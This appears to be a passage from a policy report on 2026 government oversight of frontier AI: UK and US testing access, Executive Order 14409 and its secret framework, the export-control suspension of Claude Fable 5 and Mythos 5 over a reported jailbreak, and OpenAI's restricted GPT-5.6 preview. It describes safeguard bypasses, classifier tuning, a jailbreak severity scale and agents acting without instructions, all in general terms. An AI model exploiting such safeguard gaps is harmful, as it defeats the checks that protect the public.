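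Britain has little leverage in such a dispute because none of the major developers is based there. When reporters asked how secure the new access was, Narayan replied that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology", one has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

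## The US executive order of June 2026 and the federal testing centre

The United States has leverage that Britain lacks, because most leading developers are American. Even so, its testing centre, CAISI, has worked by agreement with developers from the start. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards within the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 (House Science Committee, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed the institute in June 2025, and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing and research.

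### Test access by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

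Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release and carry out research with the developer. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The stated aims are to share information, encourage voluntary improvements and keep the government informed about AI capabilities. NIST mentions no power to delay or refuse a release.

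Governments can also get access to advanced models as users. Gold reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that about a week before the May agreements, OpenAI offered its most advanced models to vetted users at all levels of government to help them get ahead of AI-enabled threats. Gold names no model, but the offer probably included GPT-5.5, which UK AISI was testing that spring. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI presumably also covered GPT-5.5, since it was a major new model. An agency might use the model to look for flaws in its own network, whereas CAISI's testers are trying to learn about the model itself.

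Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls the May agreements a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. The change was largely a response to Mythos Preview. In late April the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director met twice with companies and trade groups about this and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office was also discussing a plan to make the Pentagon test the safety of models before federal, state and local governments used them. The order that followed a month later was milder than this plan.

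### What the order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry had argued that a longer review period would delay products. The signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).

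The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop a classified way of measuring advanced cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A model that was weak at hacking but dangerous in another field, such as biology, would therefore fall outside the order. The order does not define the term by size, cost or any published test score, so developers cannot work out from the text whether their own model is covered and have to ask.

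| Task | Agencies responsible |
|---|---|
| Develop the classified tests, set the threshold and design the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others |
| Decide whether a particular model is covered | The director of the NSA, consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA and others from the Defense Department |
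| Set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | The Treasury, consulting the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA |
| Help local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate | CISA, consulting the White House budget office and others |

CAISI does not appear in the order. Agencies consult its parent, NIST, when they design the tests and the framework, but the NSA need not consult NIST about a particular model. The order thus gives the decision to an intelligence agency, although CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had already completed more than 40 evaluations. The NSA is expert at breaking into computers and can easily handle classified material. It also conducts espionage, so it may want early access to a powerful model for its own operations as well as for defence.

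Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, which can be a different date. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, 30 days before the partners and 60 days before the public. If the developer skips the partner stage, the text does not make clear which date to count back from. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered a model for three days would still be within the terms. CAISI's specialists saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours, so a review of a few days would leave little time to recheck anything they found.

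Under the order, a developer that joins the framework also chooses the trusted partners together with the government. Anthropic had picked Glasswing's members itself.

Under the order, the government must protect what developers hand over, through "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It also keeps its own tests classified and shares the assessments with developers and researchers only as it sees fit. A closing clause says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose model leaked from an agency could not sue under the order and would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

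The order grants no power to approve or block a release. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The order sets no consequence for a model that does badly in the tests and does not oblige its developer to fix anything before launch. However, another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Within weeks, the government had used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. GPT-5.6 was the first launch that the order shaped. Developers deciding whether to volunteer for a review knew that the government could also act without their consent.

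The clearinghouse has received less attention than the testing scheme, but it deals with the problem that Glasswing ran into. It is meant to keep organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first. That could reduce the burden on maintainers who receive several reports of the same bug, but it would not give them more people to write fixes. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the clearinghouse.

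According to the same analysis, a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risk. The analysis also warns that gathering sensitive details about models and vulnerabilities in federal systems would make those systems a target.

### The framework finished in August

Agencies had until 1 August to complete the tests and the framework. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Nvidia staff also took part, according to Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework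 under wraps*, 2026).

Accounts differ on how much the developers knew beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day of the meeting. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version.

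Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from the order and from unnamed sources. The framework should explain how a developer finds out whether its model is covered, what protections apply while the government has the model, and which partners get it early. The tests assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. Semafor's *View* column cites a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to the most advanced American products and exempt cheaper ones. If so, it would not cover strong Chinese open-weight models, although the best of them are only months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability.

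Sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. The day before, the official had said the government need not "broadcast" something to everybody merely because it was unclassified. The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. Outsiders therefore learn about reviews when someone chooses to mention them. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive".

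The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued for it on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) claims that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without any law authorising it. The order leaves that choice to developers, but the claim is closer to what happened in June.

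The first release of records, in mid-September, ran to 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of it blacked out, apart from the names of some officials involved. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of another 30 records, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal followed a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists some of the documents from the government's index, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a draft of the executive order from 24 May.

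The index confirms that the framework exists and is short. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which protect classified national security information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged communications within the government. The first is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified, though perhaps only parts of it are classified. The third is an odd exemption to claim for terms that officials had already discussed with companies.

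Some secrecy is easy to defend, because developers could train on the test tasks if they were published. Semafor's columnist also argues that the framework's practical use is to let the government see early what is coming, which could help with both attack and defence, and that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. These are good reasons to hide the tasks, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not the procedure, such as how long a review lasts, how agencies store a model and how a company becomes a trusted partner. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes a similar distinction, and warns that outsiders will suspect favouritism whether the government clears a model or objects to it.

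Secrecy also affects competition, because companies that have read the framework can plan launches around it, while others must decide whether to volunteer without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework.

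Axios also could not establish whether any allied governments would count as trusted partners. In September, the administration's request that developers withhold models from UK AISI suggested that even Britain might have to wait. In October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Neither the administration nor the companies had confirmed the report when Reuters relayed it.

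### Nobody to check the NSA's judgment

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, which Mingyan Liu wrote for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, is the most detailed proposal for fixing the order. She objects that the director of the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. If the tests are badly designed or the agency misreads a result, no qualified outsider can notice. She also objects that the order has no criteria for trusted partners, so a company that officials reject cannot tell whether they treated it fairly.

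If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model escapes the review, and if it is too low, developers hand over models that pose little risk and the testers spend their time on them. OpenAI's capability thresholds also leave a lot to judgment, but critics can read and dispute the definitions.

To address the first gap, Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, private bodies that work mainly for the government. She suggests MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings, staff who know the field and existing contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. For the second gap, she proposes that NIST, in consultation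 with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

The research centres would be well protected from pressure by developers but less protected from pressure by the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would be both their client and the body whose work they were checking. They could still catch technical mistakes, which is mainly what Liu wants from them. An extra assessor would also take up time in a review that can last at most 30 days. Publishing criteria for partners would be cheaper and quicker, and would reveal nothing about the tests. Neither change would get a developer to take part if it had declined, which is why some lawmakers want compulsory testing.

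### A small centre with a new name

CAISI could provide a second opinion within the government, but it has little money. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Anthropic promised Glasswing's partners up to ten times CAISI's allocation in free use of a single model. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the allocation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that the centre lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous tests, though she thought the May agreements could bring it more resources.

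CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations shows that it is experienced and that developers do send it models. But an evaluation might be a few automated runs or weeks of work by specialists, and NIST's announcement does not break the total down. Testing also takes more work now that models have become agents. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. A small staff can read the full records for only a few models at a time.

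The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. Chris Fall, whom MeriTalk described as newly appointed in early May, left after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Technical staff can still run tests, but without a permanent head the centre is in a weak position to argue with the NSA or a developer about what the results mean.

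Its findings have also become harder to see. In June administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI's joint evaluation with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still came out in July. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

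It still publishes guidance. In October, with the NSA and CISA, it issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent acts without instructions during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include reporting an incident to the government and confirming that it is contained before agents resume work. This advice is useful to developers but does not help anyone judge a particular model.

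By then the centre had its third name in about three years. On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications wherever the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Only the vocabulary appears to have changed.

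Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked officials at the federal testing centre to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that the arrangement could politicise technical decisions, and that officials might alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees a wider move to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks consumer protection, privacy and civil rights are losing attention as a result.

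Supporters of a closer connection reply that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because the order gave CAISI no formal role, and direct access to the White House might bring its results to decision-makers. By early November these benefits were still hypothetical. The Associated Press reported that the centre's budget was $10 million, and Congress would have to approve any large increase.

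The centre has always been exposed to political influence because the commerce secretary sets its duties. Its published reports were the main protection against interference, because developers and other researchers could compare them with their own results. While the reports remain on hold, an official could soften a finding with little risk of discovery. An informal reporting line makes this worse, because it may leave no record of who asked for a change. Closer ties to the White House would be much less worrying if the centre resumed publishing its results, even with sensitive details removed.

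## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: withdrawn under export controls

A week after President Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale. Three days later the Commerce Department restricted it under export law, and Anthropic switched it off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the restriction the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

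### One model in two forms

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners, beginning with Glasswing's members, as an upgrade from Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview.

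Fable 5's main new safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier detects one of these subjects, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers strictly enough that they also catch some harmless requests, and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

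In the system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model it has evaluated on cyber tasks. On skills such as building exploits, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview, so the larger change in June was how many people could use a model of this class. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers passed those tasks to that model.

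The cyber tests included ExploitBench, CyberGym, a Firefox trial and an assessment by UK AISI. UK AISI also tested the safeguards, as did Anthropic's red team, other outside testers and participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. This conclusion mattered because a user who got past all the safeguards would have the abilities that Anthropic had kept from the public in April.

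Anthropic had been in close contact with the government before the launch. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Since about late April, Anthropic had also been working with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several White House offices on the approach behind the executive order.

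Some officials nevertheless felt misled. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* quotes an unnamed official who told Axios, "They screwed us", and reports that officials appeared to accuse Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 without explicit approval. The order's text does little to support that complaint, since it rules out mandatory preclearance and the voluntary framework did not exist yet. Officials may still have expected Anthropic to wait for an informal go-ahead.

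### What the Commerce Department ordered

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to stop semiconductor sales to specific buyers in China, but never on this scale.

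News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it.

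The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The bar therefore covered an engineer in California on a temporary visa but not a colleague with a green card. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. It did not affect the company's other models.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

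- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick did not say in the letter why either ground applied. Anthropic later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the directive came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

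### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Passport checks would have taken time and missed some people. As a hypothetical example, if a model had 100 million foreign users, a check that caught 99.9% of them would still admit 100,000, each a possible violation.

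Business customers made the problem harder because many connect a model to their own software, which sends requests automatically. The developer can see which company is paying, but often not which employee made the request. National Law Review warns that a customer's internal tools and autonomous agents could pass a foreign employee's work to a restricted model without anyone deciding to.

Anthropic might eventually have identified Mythos 5's foreign users, since it knew every organisation that had access. But those organisations employ foreigners too, so each would have had to check its own staff. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models could also exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

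The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also cut off Glasswing's defenders from Mythos 5. Including Mythos 5 makes sense if the government was worried about foreign access to the underlying model in general, but not if it only wanted the bypass fixed.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure in a statement on 12 June. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that recalling a product over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set by statute.

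Anthropic later said that in one case in the Amazon report, Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless but close to dangerous ones, and it said the bypass let through only requests of that kind.

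The government has published much less. The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg. The fullest early account came from David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, who still co-chaired a presidential advisory council. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks described the export control as a reluctant response and rejected the idea that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could be minor. His account is second-hand; he said it was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

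BIS head Jeffrey Kessler answered questions about the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of the Commerce Department handled such assessments, and cited CAISI.

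That answer is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic says the government's own testers found. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its own account, and even strong safeguards can have a gap.

Other claims come from unnamed sources who spoke to Semafor. One, a person close to the White House, said Jassy had been in contact with the administration. Another said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised that suspicion when they discussed the bypass. If the suspicion was well founded, it would explain the order's breadth better than the Amazon report does, but nobody has published evidence for it.

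The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, also judged that they involved defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The government's better argument is that if the safeguards had one gap, they may have others. Anthropic had said publicly for two months that models of this class were dangerous without strong safeguards, so officials had some reason to take an early failure seriously even if it had caused no harm.

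Critics suspected that the export controls were retaliation. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms the Pentagon wanted (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. His reaction made Sacks's denial harder to believe, though it does not show why the Commerce Department acted.

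### How the suspension ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. The department restored access in two stages.

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick's first letter | No customers | No customers |
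| 26 June | Second letter | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | No customers until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

In the second letter, Lutnick replaced the nationality test with a list of organisations, which Anthropic could enforce. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

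The controls on both models ended on 30 June, about 18 days after they began. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

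Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. However, the new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic also started a programme for researchers to report new jailbreaks and set up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

To make future disputes easier to settle, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four criteria:

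1. How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
2. For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
3. How much effort does it take to turn it into an actual attack?
4. How easily can someone find out about it?

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. The scale alone would not have settled the argument in June, because the two sides disagreed about the facts as well as how to weigh them. But officials would at least have known from it which facts to ask for.

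Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended what the company was already doing. The promises remain voluntary in form, but Anthropic made them to a department that could shut its product down again. The executive order did not require government approval, but Lutnick wrote on X when announcing the return that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

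Not all Glasswing partners regained access to Mythos 5 immediately after the export controls ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones. In practice, the remaining limit was closer to a request than a legal restriction.

### What is exported when a foreigner sends a prompt

Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to correct a payroll program. The request goes to a data centre, where the model runs and sends back an answer. The model itself stays on the servers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might treat as the export.

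| Possible export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Users never receive the weights |
| The answer | Foreigners who receive controlled information, such as some exploits | Most answers contain nothing of the kind |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had not treated remote use of software as an export |

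Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. Even inside the United States, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule could justify limits on some of Anthropic's staff, but not on the engineer in Toronto, who never handles the weights.

Some answers might count as controlled technology, which the law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A working exploit might qualify, but a corrected payroll program would not. Lutnick, however, had restricted the models as a whole, and according to Mayer Brown, his letter does not identify any controlled item for which they are necessary. To ban every answer, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point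 in dispute.

The order therefore depends largely on treating access as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Lawmakers would have little need for the bill if BIS already had that power, though they might pass it to remove doubt.

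Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one answer the government might give, that foreign users could distil the model by asking it enough questions, and so obtain much of its ability without its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the essay points out that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it is a better reason to control bulk use than to bar someone from sending a single prompt.

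The military intelligence rule fits poorly too. It covers a short list of countries, yet the order also barred users in Canada and Britain. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use them, but finds no precedent for extending the rule to every foreigner in the world. Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the general legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that using a model remotely counted as an export.

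### Few ways to challenge the order

Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate with the department rather than apply for a licence or go to court. Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. The order therefore took effect without interagency review.

On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. The last question matters because a company that does not know the criteria can only keep offering changes until officials are satisfied. The members' letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asks whether the department followed the interagency and public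 notice process that the Export Control Reform Act sets out for emerging technologies.

Legion Legaltech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority. The controls ended a week later, before the court could make much progress on the dispute over what counts as an export.

Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish a control with technical parameters, so developers would know in advance which models it covered. In July Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules for releasing frontier models. He also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process. OpenAI had already agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request, on the same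 day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5.

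## GPT-5.6: a limited preview at the government's request

GPT-5.6 is a family of three OpenAI models: Sol, the strongest; Terra, a mid-priced model for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had been showing them to US officials for about a month before the launch, and Sam Altman had meetings at the White House in early June. The briefings began before Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5, so fear of a similar order can't explain why OpenAI started them.

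The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict access, according to a Politico report relayed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

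Altman told staff about the limit on 24 June and discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the same day. The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. OpenAI intended to add others the following week and hoped to release the models generally within weeks. Late on 7 July, it announced a date for the general release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted its limits, and the public release began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview opened.

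### How companies got access

OpenAI proposed the partners and the government approved them. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives say the company sent officials a list and got feedback on it, but they could not share details of how the White House judged the names. Tom's Hardware describes the customers as handpicked by the government, which overstates the government's role if OpenAI drew up the list. Partners used the models through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

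Altman and OpenAI described the government's part differently. In a memo to staff on 25 June, quoted by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". A day later, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) referred to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman's wording means that officials could turn a customer away, while the public wording might suggest that OpenAI had simply kept them informed.

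The other reports support Altman's version. Axios reported that OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company itself said on 26 June that customers needed government clearance. The public wording was accurate but omitted what companies hoping for access most needed to know.

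### What the government tested meanwhile

CAISI ran the government's tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer its questions. In an interview with CNBC (2026) on the day of the public release, Altman said that when officials found something, OpenAI would either fix it or argue that the behaviour was good. He said the company had made "many changes" this way and called the government's technical ability impressive. He did not say what the changes were, as *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) notes.

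OpenAI kept testing the safeguards during the preview by having people attack them, and it used the partners' feedback to learn whether they interfered with normal work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published at the public release, says that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Because the safeguards also interrupt some harmless work, users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The comparison is with older models, not with Sol as it stood on 26 June, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards improved during the 13 days.

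### What Sol could do

OpenAI rated all three models High for cyber risk and none Critical. Terra and Luna were the first smaller members of an OpenAI model family to get a High rating in any category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes the tests, and OpenAI added more scores in July. The last two rows of the table come from Irregular, the outside security lab that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex.

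| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag set | Solve 63 puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved | 88.1% | 96.7% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find and trigger flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines, with only broad hints | 45.8% | 71.2% |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible towards full control from 41 known Chrome flaws | 47.9% | 73.5% |
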